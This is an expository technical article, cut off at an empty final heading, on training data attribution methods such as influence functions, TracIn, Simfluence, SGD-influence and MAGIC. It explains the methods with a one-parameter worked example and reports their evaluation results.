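# Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data through the training run: TracIn, SGD-influence, Simfluence and SOURCE

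## What it means for a training example to influence a model

Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model, such as a wrong label on an image or a sentence that a language model produced. Engineers use it to debug errors, find mislabelled or poisoned data and select better training sets. In principle, they could measure an example's contribution by deleting it, training the model again and comparing the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers look for estimates that need only one run or a few.

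The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from robust statistics and uses only the finished model. It assumes that training reached an optimum, but modern neural networks often don't reach one. Other methods follow the training run. TracIn measures an example's influence by the changes in loss at the steps that used it, and Simfluence learns to simulate runs. SGD-influence and MAGIC differentiate through every update, while SOURCE approximates the same derivative from a few saved copies of the model. These methods can give different results even when each calculation is sound, because "influence" refers to several different quantities.

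### A training run in two steps

A neural network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes with respect to the parameters; it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way:

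new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient over the batch

The training run is the sequence of parameter values from initialization to the final model, along with the batches that produced them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in the run. The query is the example or measured behaviour, usually a loss, that we want to explain.

A model with a single parameter w is enough to show the difficulties. Let w start at 0, with step size 0.5 and one example per batch. Example A has loss ½(w − 1)², which pulls w towards 1, and example B has loss ½(w − 3)², which pulls w towards 3. The query has loss ½(w − 2)². The first step uses A, whose loss has gradient −1 at w = 0, and takes w to 0.5. The second step uses B, whose loss has gradient −2.5 at w = 0.5, and takes w to 1.75. The query loss falls from 2 to 1.125 and then to 0.031.

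If we repeat the run without A, leaving its step empty, B's step takes w from 0 to 1.5 and the query loss ends at 0.125, 0.094 higher than in the original run. Without B, w stops at 0.5 and the final loss is 1.094 higher. A positive removal effect means that removing the example raises the loss, so both examples helped in this run, B far more than A.

### The influence function and its assumptions

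Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern machine learning. Their derivation starts from a model at the minimum of its average training loss, where the gradient is zero. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum shifts to a point where the gradient is zero again. How far it shifts depends on how hard z pushes, which is its gradient, and on how strongly the rest of the data resists, which is the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes that curvature. To first order the parameters move by −ε H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. Removing one of n examples amounts to setting ε = −1/n, and multiplying by the query gradient turns the shift in parameters into a change in query loss:

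removal effect ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions behind this formula: an optimum exists, it is unique, and training found it. Simple convex models can meet all three. Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining for a regularised logistic regression on images of handwritten digits.

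The two-step run does not meet them. The average of the two losses has its minimum at w = 2, but training stopped at 1.75. At that point the query gradient is −0.25, the gradient of A's loss is 0.75 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing A changes the query loss by ½ × (−0.25) × 0.75 = −0.094. The true effect in this run is +0.094. (The equal size is a coincidence.) By the end of training w has passed 1, so a step on A's loss would move it back, away from the query's optimum, and the formula therefore predicts that removing A helps. But SGD used A when w was 0, and that step moved w toward the query's optimum. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses gradients only from the end of training.

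Real networks violate these assumptions. Their loss is not even weakly convex, and optimisers usually converge to saddle points (*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, 2023), so the formula has no single optimum to track. Practitioners also stop training early, to save computation or avoid overfitting. By then the optimiser has made most of its progress along steeply curved directions and little along shallow ones, whereas the inverse Hessian gives shallow directions their full weight. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss still curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H.

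The formula also has no term for when an example appeared, which is a problem when a model is trained on one dataset and then another, as with foundation models. To estimate what an example from the first stage contributed, the analyst can only pool the two datasets, which assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both. But the second stage may have erased part of what the model learned in the first, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

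Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network that had not converged and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its final parameters rather than from scratch. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports much poorer estimates for a variety of deep networks.

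To find the source of the mismatch, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and retrained from the original initialisation after each deletion. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between influence estimates and the true change in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Each correlation is uncertain because it rests on only 20 deletions, but none is close to high enough for useful prediction. Most of the discrepancy came from damping, incomplete convergence, and the difference between retraining from scratch and starting from the finished model. Errors in the linear approximation and in the numerical inversion of H contributed much less. The same estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the change in test loss from starting at the finished model and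 lowering the example's weight, while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their present values. An influence function can therefore accurately predict the effect of a local adjustment to the finished model even when it poorly predicts the effect of retraining.

Influence functions can also be defended without assuming convexity. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies the derivative of the final parameters through the whole SGD run. It proves that, when the run settles into a local minimum and some technical conditions hold, this derivative approaches the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the derivative and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training. If this holds for larger models,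 the lack of a unique optimum is less of a problem than it seemed, and the main question is whether training ran long enough.

### Three quantities under one name

The run-specific removal effect is the change in the query when one repeats the run without the example, keeping the same start and data order. For A, it is +0.094. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls the corresponding task "single-model" attribution.

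The average removal effect is the mean of that change over random starts and data orders. In the toy model only the order can vary. With B first, w goes from 0 to 1.5 and then back to 1.25, for a final query loss of 0.281. Without A, w stays at 1.5, where the loss is 0.125, so removing A changes the loss by −0.156. The average over the two orders is −0.031, so A was slightly harmful on average, although it helped in one of the two runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) warn in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that even the random seed can significantly affect an example's influence.

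Influence can also be measured without considering removal, by dividing the loss reduction that occurred in the run among the training examples. A's step lowered the query loss by 0.875 and B's by 1.094, which add up to the full drop from 2 to 0.031. TracIn is meant to estimate these shares. B's share equals its run-specific removal effect because B came last. A's share is more than nine times its removal effect, because without A the later step on B starts from a higher loss and achieves most of the reduction that A's step would have.

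| Quantity | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect, order A then B | +0.094 | +1.094 |
| Removal effect, order B then A | −0.156 | +0.844 |
| Average removal effect | −0.031 | +0.969 |
| Influence function at w = 1.75 | −0.094 | +0.156 |
| Loss reduction at the example's own step, order A then B | 0.875 | 1.094 |

For A, the influence function happens to have the same sign as the average effect, but it is three times as large. For B, it also has the same sign but is much smaller than the average effect.

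Investigating the output of one deployed model requires the run-specific effect, while choosing data for the next training run requires the average effect, since the outcome of that run isn't known in advance. Ilyas and Engstrom make this difference precise by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean outcome over random seeds, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of the outcome around that mean, which no method based on the data alone can remove. Fixing the seed makes this variance zero. Repeating a good run-specific method over many seeds also gives the average effect, but the average does not show what happened in a particular run.

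The average change in a model's prediction across training runs can miss an example's effect on how much the runs vary. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

### Checking predictions by retraining

Similarity is a poor guide to whether an attribution is correct, since a training image can resemble the query and have little effect on it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, argued that a useful method should predict what happens when the training set changes, and they introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure this. The procedure has four steps:

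1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, often half.
2. Train models on each subset and record the query value.
3. Predict that value by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, where a score estimates what the example's presence does to the query value.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, and average it over many queries.

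A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Bae, Lin and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained the model 5 to 100 times on each, so a single benchmark required at least 500 training runs.

The LDS compares ranks, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold gets the same score. Inconsistent scaling within one attribution does lower the LDS, because the prediction is a sum of scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that one outlying score may be enough to produce a poor LDS. The standard version also averages the retrained models over seeds, so it tests average effects. A method that correctly gave A's effect in the first toy run would have the wrong sign by this standard. To test run-specific predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom compute the same correlation with the starting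 point and data order fixed.

Averaging over a handful of seeds still leaves some noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the ratio of the variance between retrainings on the same subset to the variance between subsets. With half the data removed, the median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task (QNLI) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. This noise moves the LDS towards zero. If the LDS is computed with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the measured score is the true score divided by √(1 + ratio/R), where R is the number of retrainings per subset. On CIFAR-10 with five retrainings, a perfect method would score about 0.77. Scores from different datasets or protocols are therefore hard to compare directly. Vary and colleagues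 show how to correct for the noise by estimating it from as few as two retrainings per subset.

When only one example is missing, the signal is far weaker but the noise is about the same. In that setting, the correlations dropped significantly for every method that Bae, Lin and colleagues tested. Earlier researchers had taken such results as evidence against influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond that the test is "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so it takes many runs to detect the difference.

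In *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training of a small GPT-2 model took 2,550 training runs. Each of 50 seeds required one run with all the examples and 50 runs that each left out a different one. Within a seed, every run had the same initialisation and the same batches, except that the deleted example was not replaced in its batch, so later batches did not shift. The difference between a full and a reduced run with the same seed is therefore a run-specific removal effect, and the mean over seeds estimates the average effect.

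## Crediting examples with changes in loss: TracIn and Simfluence

Few people can afford thousands of training runs to learn what 50 examples contributed. TracIn needs only one run, because it adds up how far the query loss fell at the steps that used an example instead of estimating what would have happened without that example.

### Deriving TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised run with one example per step. The score of a training example z is

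ideal score = sum, over the steps that used z, of (query loss before the step − query loss after it)

They call an example with a positive score a proponent and one with a negative score an opponent. They also prove that the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in query loss between the start and end of training. Each step belongs to exactly one example, so the sum counts every step once and the intermediate losses cancel. In the running example, A's 0.875 and B's 1.094 add up to the full drop of 1.969.

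The ideal score is impractical for two reasons. It requires choosing the query before training, so that its loss can be recorded at every step. There is also no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the examples when a step uses a batch of them.

A first-order approximation solves the batch problem. For a small step, the change in query loss is roughly the query gradient multiplied by the change in parameters. Under SGD with one example per step, the change in parameters is minus the step size times the gradient on z. The drop in query loss at that step is therefore

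drop ≈ step size × ∇L(query) · ∇L(z)

with both gradients taken just before the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the query loss. TracIn is the sum of these products over the steps that used z. With batches of b examples, the parameters move along the average of b gradients, so the approximate drop splits into b terms and each example receives its own, divided by b. A single batch can thus contain both proponents and opponents.

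In the running example, A's first-order score is 0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = 1.0 and B's is 0.5 × (−1.5) × (−2.5) = 1.875. Both are too high, adding up to 2.875 instead of 1.969. The approximation assumes that the slope at the start of a step stays the same throughout it, but the query loss flattens as w approaches 2. The error is worse for B because its step is more than twice as long. Real training usually takes much smaller steps. On a network with 240,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues compared the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation within a step, but it doesn't test whether the total score predicts anything about retraining.

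TracIn still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a handful of checkpoints:

TracInCP score = sum over checkpoints of step size × ∇L(query) · ∇L(z)

TracInCP scores every training example at each checkpoint, including examples that the run did not use near that point. The derivation assumes that the run uses each example once between checkpoints and keeps the step size constant in between. TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training set, by estimating what a step on it would have done.

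The choice of checkpoints can change the sign of an example's score. In the running example, using only the final checkpoint, at w = 1.75, gives A a score of −0.094, which makes it an opponent even though its own step lowered the query loss. Using only a checkpoint at the start gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 3.0. On the digits network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, since gradients become tiny after convergence.

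### Credit without removal

In the running example, A's credit is more than nine times its removal effect, because TracIn counts the drop in loss at A's own step and ignores how later steps change it. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model would be much worse without that training example.

Pruthi and colleagues reply that removal is a worse measure when the data contain copies or near copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal. TracIn still credits them. This is a sound point, but the ideal score also handles copies badly. It favours whichever copy came first, when there was more loss to remove. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two identical examples can receive ideal scores that differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP avoids this, since identical examples have identical gradients at every checkpoint. Neither version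 gives the effect of deleting all the copies at once, which an engineer with a poisoned dataset would want to know.

### Finding mislabelled images

The main test of TracIn used self-influence, an example's score for its own loss. A mislabelled example should have high self-influence because training on the rest of the data does little to teach the model the wrong label, so most of the fall in the example's loss has to come from the training steps on that example.

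Pruthi and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels. For each altered image, they chose the wrong label that a model trained on clean data had rated most likely. They ranked the training images by self-influence. The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions found less than 50% by the same point, as did representer points, a method that breaks a prediction down into contributions from training examples at the last layer. Correcting the labels found by TracInCP also improved test accuracy more. All three methods used only the network's last layer, because inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation.

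This is good evidence for TracInCP as a data-cleaning tool, but weaker evidence about influence between examples. When the query and the training example are the same, the dot product is the squared length of one gradient, so the ranking shows which images had large gradients at the chosen checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints probably helped because the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels by the end of training, including most of the wrong ones, and gradients on well-fitted examples tend to be small.

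### Gradient size, Adam and LESS

The same sensitivity to gradient size also causes problems when the query is a different example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that gradient sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set. A few badly predicted examples may then look influential for every query, while confidently predicted ones look irrelevant. Their remedy, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), scales every gradient to length 1 before taking the dot product, so that only the gradients' directions affect the score.

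Normalised scores can still do worse than a simple baseline. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested GAS in online reinforcement learning, where a model trains on outputs, or rollouts, that it has just generated. In one test on 882 pairs of rollouts, GAS had an AUC of 0.669, where 0.5 is chance. A baseline using only the average log-probability of each rollout's tokens reached 0.724. After the researchers controlled for this baseline, GAS still beat chance on two of three random seeds.

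TracIn's formula also assumes plain SGD, whereas most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter and include momentum from earlier gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how this mismatch affects SGD-influence, which makes the same assumption. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, using AdamW's update rule instead of SGD's raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate.

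Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to Adam in order to choose data for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests. The user supplies a few examples of a target skill, and LESS searches a large pool for training examples likely to improve it. Its score is

LESS score = sum over epochs of learning rate × cosine(query gradient, Adam update for z)

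The Adam update replaces the raw gradient, and the cosine replaces the dot product. The second change is needed because a long answer's gradient, averaged over many tokens, tends to be small. The original formula was therefore strongly biased towards short answers, which made the selected data worse.

Data selection is also circular, because the score needs checkpoints, and the checkpoints depend on which data the score selects. Xia and colleagues avoid this with a four-epoch warm-up run on a random 5% of their pool of about 270,000 examples. To save memory, they use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and they compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Training on the highest-scoring 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool. The selected data also worked for larger models and models from other families.

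Later work partly supports this approach. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reports that studies of such methods often omit the untuned model as a baseline and don't separate the effect of how they represent examples from the effect of how they select them. When it separated the two, gradient-based representations still did best at small budgets, when combined with a greedy round-robin rule that picks for each query in turn. LESS instead ranks candidates by their highest score on any subtask and takes the top ones. These experiments show that gradient scores help to choose useful sets of data, which is easier than predicting the effect of one example.

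### Simfluence: learning to predict the loss

TracIn gives each example one number and adds the numbers up. This can't represent an example that helps early in training and becomes useless once the model has learned the same thing elsewhere. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, replace the score with a simulator. The user specifies which examples a run will use and in what order, and the simulator predicts the query loss after every step:

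next loss = α × current loss + β

Each training example has a multiplicative and an additive parameter. A batch's α is the sum of its examples' multiplicative parameters, and its β is the sum of their additive parameters. The simulator learns the per-example parameters by regularised linear regression on the losses recorded in past runs. It needs no gradients or checkpoints, and it can predict other metrics, such as accuracy, in the same way.

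Guu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with two examples that each have α = 0.5 and β = 0. If the query loss starts at 100, a step on one example lowers it to 50, and a step on the other then lowers it to 25. Ideal TracIn would credit whichever example came first with 50 and the other with 25, even though the two are interchangeable. Removing either one would leave the final loss at 50 instead of 25.

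Averaging the credit over both orders gives each example 37.5, but this still doesn't correctly predict the effect of removing one. With one example missing, an additive model predicts a final loss of 62.5 instead of 50. With a third copy added, it predicts −12.5, which is impossible for most losses, while the multiplicative rule gives 12.5.

TracIn is the special case in which α always equals 1, so the regression fits only β. With one example per step and no regularisation, the best β for an example is minus the average drop in loss over the steps that used it. This is the ideal TracIn score up to a constant factor, if the runs used all examples equally often. TracInCP fits the same additive model to hypothetical drops computed from gradients at the checkpoints.

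The running example shows what α adds. In the order A then B, the step on A lowers the query loss from 2 to 1.125. In the order B then A, it raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.281. A simulator with α = 0.45 and β = 0.225 for A reproduces both changes. With these values, A lowers the loss when it is above about 0.41 and raises it when it is below. An additive simulator can only give A its average drop of 0.359 in every position, which doesn't match A's removal effect in either order.

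### How well the simulations match real runs

Guu and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a specific task. They did 32 runs for each combination of task, model and tuning method. They fitted the simulators on 20 runs, used two to set the strength of regularisation and held out 10 for evaluation. On COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible next sentence, and RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, each run used 64 examples drawn from a pool of 100.

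The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses on held-out runs. The model was T0, with 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned only a small part of it.

| Method | COPA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 0.448 | 0.040 |
| TracInCP, all steps | 0.469 | 0.034 |
| Additive simulator (ideal TracIn) | 0.786 | 0.543 |
| Simfluence with both α and β | 0.886 | 0.887 |

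Simfluence also predicted the loss throughout training more accurately. Its mean squared error on COPA was 1.503, against 5.873 for TracInCP with 10 checkpoints, even though Guu and colleagues rescaled TracInCP's predictions to fit the true losses as closely as possible.

TracInCP did worse mostly because it estimates changes in loss from gradients. The additive simulator and TracInCP with all steps have the same additive form, but the simulator uses observed drops in loss and TracInCP uses estimated ones. On both tasks, this difference accounts for more of the gap than adding α does. Part of the error in the estimates comes from TracInCP's assumption that the optimiser is SGD.

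These correlations compare the ranking of test examples by predicted loss with their ranking by actual loss within one run, whereas the LDS compares different training sets for the same query. A simulator can therefore score well on these correlations partly by learning which test examples are hard, which doesn't require learning which training examples affect them.

The results were also weaker when Guu and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters. For T0, the correlation was 0.628 on COPA and 0.813 on RTE. For T5, another language model, it was 0.565 on COPA, 0.399 on RTE and 0.383 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers do not have an explanation for these differences.

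### Costs and blind spots

The simulator has two parameters for every training example, so the past runs must include at least two steps on each example, and many more in practice. Collecting these runs is realistic for fine-tuning, which developers often repeat anyway, but seldom for pretraining, where one run can take months. *LoRIF* groups Simfluence with datamodels, which predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set and also depend on many trained models.

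Each query needs its own simulator. Guu and colleagues estimate that even the additive version takes more compute than TracInCP once there are more queries than checkpoints. Because its parameters belong to particular training examples, the simulator can't predict the effect of an example that no past run has used.

Another limitation is that the simulator's only information about the model is its current loss. In the running example, w = 1 and w = 3 give the same query loss of 0.5. A step on A leaves the loss unchanged at w = 1 but brings it to 0 at w = 3, and no choice of α and β can predict both. The simulator also cannot represent examples that have an effect only in combination. Guu and colleagues imagine one example that teaches a model that Paris is in France and another that teaches it that France is in Europe. Together they might teach it that Paris is in Europe, which neither could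 do alone.

### GPTfluence and unseen examples

In *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the restriction to known examples. Their simulator, GPTfluence, keeps the α and β rule but computes the parameters from the text of the training example and the query. A frozen language encoder turns each text into a vector, and the simulator learns to predict influence from pairs of vectors. One simulator can therefore handle all the queries in a dataset.

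Chai and colleagues tested GPTfluence on Pythia language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In instruction tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model, GPTfluence's rank correlation averaged 0.900 over five tasks, compared with 0.737 for Simfluence and 0.451 for TracInCP. In fine-tuning on single tasks, GPTfluence and Simfluence had nearly equal correlations of 0.933 and 0.931, although GPTfluence had the smaller average error.

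The simulator did less well on new data. When the training examples were new but the queries were familiar, the fine-tuning correlation was 0.913 on RTE and 0.892 on WebNLG, a task of turning structured data into text. But compared with the ordinary test, the mean squared error was about ten times as high on RTE and more than a hundred times as high on WebNLG. When the queries were new, the correlation fell to −0.024 on RTE and 0.123 on WebNLG. This suggests that the simulator had mostly learned how hard the familiar queries were. In instruction tuning, new training examples alone lowered the correlation to −0.082 on RTE and 0.358 on WebNLG.

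Chai and colleagues also tested how well GPTfluence ranks training examples directly. They flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset and searched for the errors. GPTfluence found about as many errors as random inspection and slightly fewer than TracInCP, although correcting the labels it picked gave higher test accuracy. GPTfluence still needs many past runs. Chai and colleagues used more than 350 to build their dataset, and the expense kept them from testing models with 13 billion parameters or more.

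## Differentiating through every training step: SGD-influence and MAGIC

Simfluence predicts an imagined training run by fitting a rule to many real ones. One real run can be enough if we know how each update depends on the parameters it starts from, because we can then calculate how a small change at one step affects the final parameters. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) did this for SGD in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Unlike TracIn, their method estimates the effect of removing a training example.

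### The run without the example

The SGD-influence of an example z is the final parameters of a second run that leaves out z's gradient, minus the final parameters of the original run. It is z's run-specific removal effect, measured on the parameters instead of the query.

Suppose the original run uses z once, in a batch of b examples. Until that step the two runs are identical. Just after it, they differ by

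δ = (step size / b) × ∇L(z)

because the second run did not make z's part of the move. Both runs then continue on the same batches, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ as well. To first order, the difference in gradients is Hδ, where H is now the Hessian of the current batch's loss. Each later step therefore changes the difference to

new δ ≈ δ − step size × Hδ = (I − step size × H) δ

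where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the initial δ by one such factor for every later step gives the final shift in parameters. The dot product of that shift with the final query gradient estimates the removal effect. If the run uses z in several epochs, Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of each use and add them up.

The factors describe how later training changes the difference. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the factor is 1 − step size × h. If h is zero, the difference stays the same. If the loss curves upwards, later steps usually shrink the difference, and if it curves downwards, they enlarge it.

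In the running example, leaving out A initially shifts w by 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. B's loss has curvature 1, so B's step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves −0.25. This shift is exact, since w ends at 1.5 without A and at 1.75 with it. Multiplying it by the final query gradient of −0.25 gives an estimated removal effect of 0.063. This is smaller than the true effect of 0.094 but has the right sign, unlike the influence function's estimate of −0.094.

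### Working backwards from the query

Calculating the product separately for every training example would repeat most of the work. Hara and colleagues instead carry the query gradient backwards through the run:

1. Set u to the query gradient at the final parameters.
2. At the last step, add (step size / b) × u · ∇L(z) to the score of each example z in the batch.
3. Replace u with u − step size × Hu.
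4. Go back one step and repeat from 2.

In the running example, u starts at −0.25, which gives B a score of 0.313. The update then changes u to −0.125, which gives A a score of 0.063. TracIn uses the same kind of dot product, but with the query gradient at the time of the step. For A that gradient is −2, sixteen times as large as u, because it leaves out the effect of B's later step.

A Hessian for a million parameters has a trillion entries, but the procedure only needs the product Hu. Automatic differentiation can compute this product as the gradient of u · ∇L, without forming H. Storage is the larger problem, because the method needs the batch, the step size and a full copy of the parameters for every step.

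### Hara's experiments

Hara and colleagues compared the estimates with real runs by training on only 200 examples, then retraining without each one in turn. They did this for 100 random samples from each of three datasets. The table gives the average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for logistic regression and for a network with two layers of eight units.

| Data and model | SGD-influence | Influence function |
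|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular data), logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text), logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MNIST (digits), logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups, neural network | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better than the influence function throughout, but it was still not accurate on the networks. The test was also lenient, because it compared estimates with the actual parameter shifts multiplied by the query gradient, not with the actual changes in loss. It therefore left out the error that turns 0.094 into 0.063 in the running example.

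Hara and colleagues then used the scores to clean data. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, removed the images scored as most harmful to validation loss, and retrained. When they removed 100 images, test error fell in 25 of 30 random splits on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Removing random images or outliers did not improve results significantly.

A version that went back through only the last epoch took less computation and did about as well. However, retraining in the main experiment also left out the harmful images only in the last epoch, which favours this version.

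### Preparing for queries in advance

Each new query requires another backward pass. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* by multiplying in the other order. Before seeing any query, they calculate the shift each training example causes in the final parameters and store it as a "data value embedding" (DVEmb). A query then needs only its own gradient and one dot product per training example.

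To make this computationally feasible, they replace each batch Hessian with a sum of products of the examples' gradients. The embedding of z then equals z's step minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of later examples, with larger weights for examples whose gradients resemble z's. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses more influence if many similar texts follow it.

Wang and colleagues applied DVEmb to Pythia-410M, a language model that they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text corpus. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long middle period, then rose gradually towards the end. They tested whether this pattern was useful by choosing training batches with a separate gradient-based rule. Applying the rule only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of training, worked about as well as applying it throughout.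 Applying it only in the first 4% of training gave about half the gain.

### MAGIC and REPLAY

Removing an example is the same as changing its weight in the training loss from 1 to 0. For plain SGD, Hara's estimate is the exact derivative of the query with respect to that weight, with the sign reversed. MAGIC extends the calculation to other optimisers. It treats everything the optimiser carries from one step to the next, including Adam's running averages, as a single state and differentiates the actual update rule. The result is a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training.

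Ilyas and Engstrom compute it with REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY goes backwards through the run, as Hara's method does, but does not store every state. If training is deterministic, REPLAY can recreate any state by repeating the training steps from an earlier stored one.

REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and repeats this until it has k consecutive states in memory. After differentiating through these, it deletes them and recreates the preceding ones. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 and runs the training computation about four times. With k fixed, storage grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

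Even an exact derivative is informative only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only a little. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect on the query. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite metagradients.

Adam often causes trouble because it divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite as its argument approaches zero. Adding a small constant inside the root fixes this. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred initial steps are enough to make the rest of training smooth. They treat those steps as part of the starting point, so MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in them.

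MAGIC's predictions were very accurate when training was smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained from the same starting point with the same data order. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, which they instruction-tuned with LoRA. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms.

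### The cost of many queries

One metagradient predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only on one query. In practice, computing it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and the earlier methods were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of the earlier methods hardly grows.

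*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using the linearity of differentiation. One replay can return the scores for any weighted sum of queries as easily as for a single query. The method therefore measures the scores for a small number of such sums and approximates each query's scores with the closest combination of these measurements. An extra forward pass with each replay provides the information needed to find that combination.

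The saving considerably reduces accuracy. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data, using SPELL, the version designed for the LDS. The language model was a GPT-2-style model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on short stories.

| Replays for 500 queries | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

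A second version, MAGE, minimises the total squared error in the scores. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was also lower, at 0.34. Queries with large scores dominate the total error, whereas the LDS counts every query equally.

Attributing only the average over many queries takes just one replay. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source attribution library in *Bergson* and use its version of MAGIC this way on a 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset made for removing hazardous knowledge from models. MAGIC then scored each token by its effect on the average loss on a biosecurity test.

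Retraining without the 10% of tokens that had the most influence raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. This is evidence that MAGIC can find important data at a much larger scale than in the LDS experiments. But random filtering is a weak baseline. A simple filter for biological terms might also have beaten it, and Quirke and colleagues do not report that comparison.

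### Why an exact derivative can mispredict a removal

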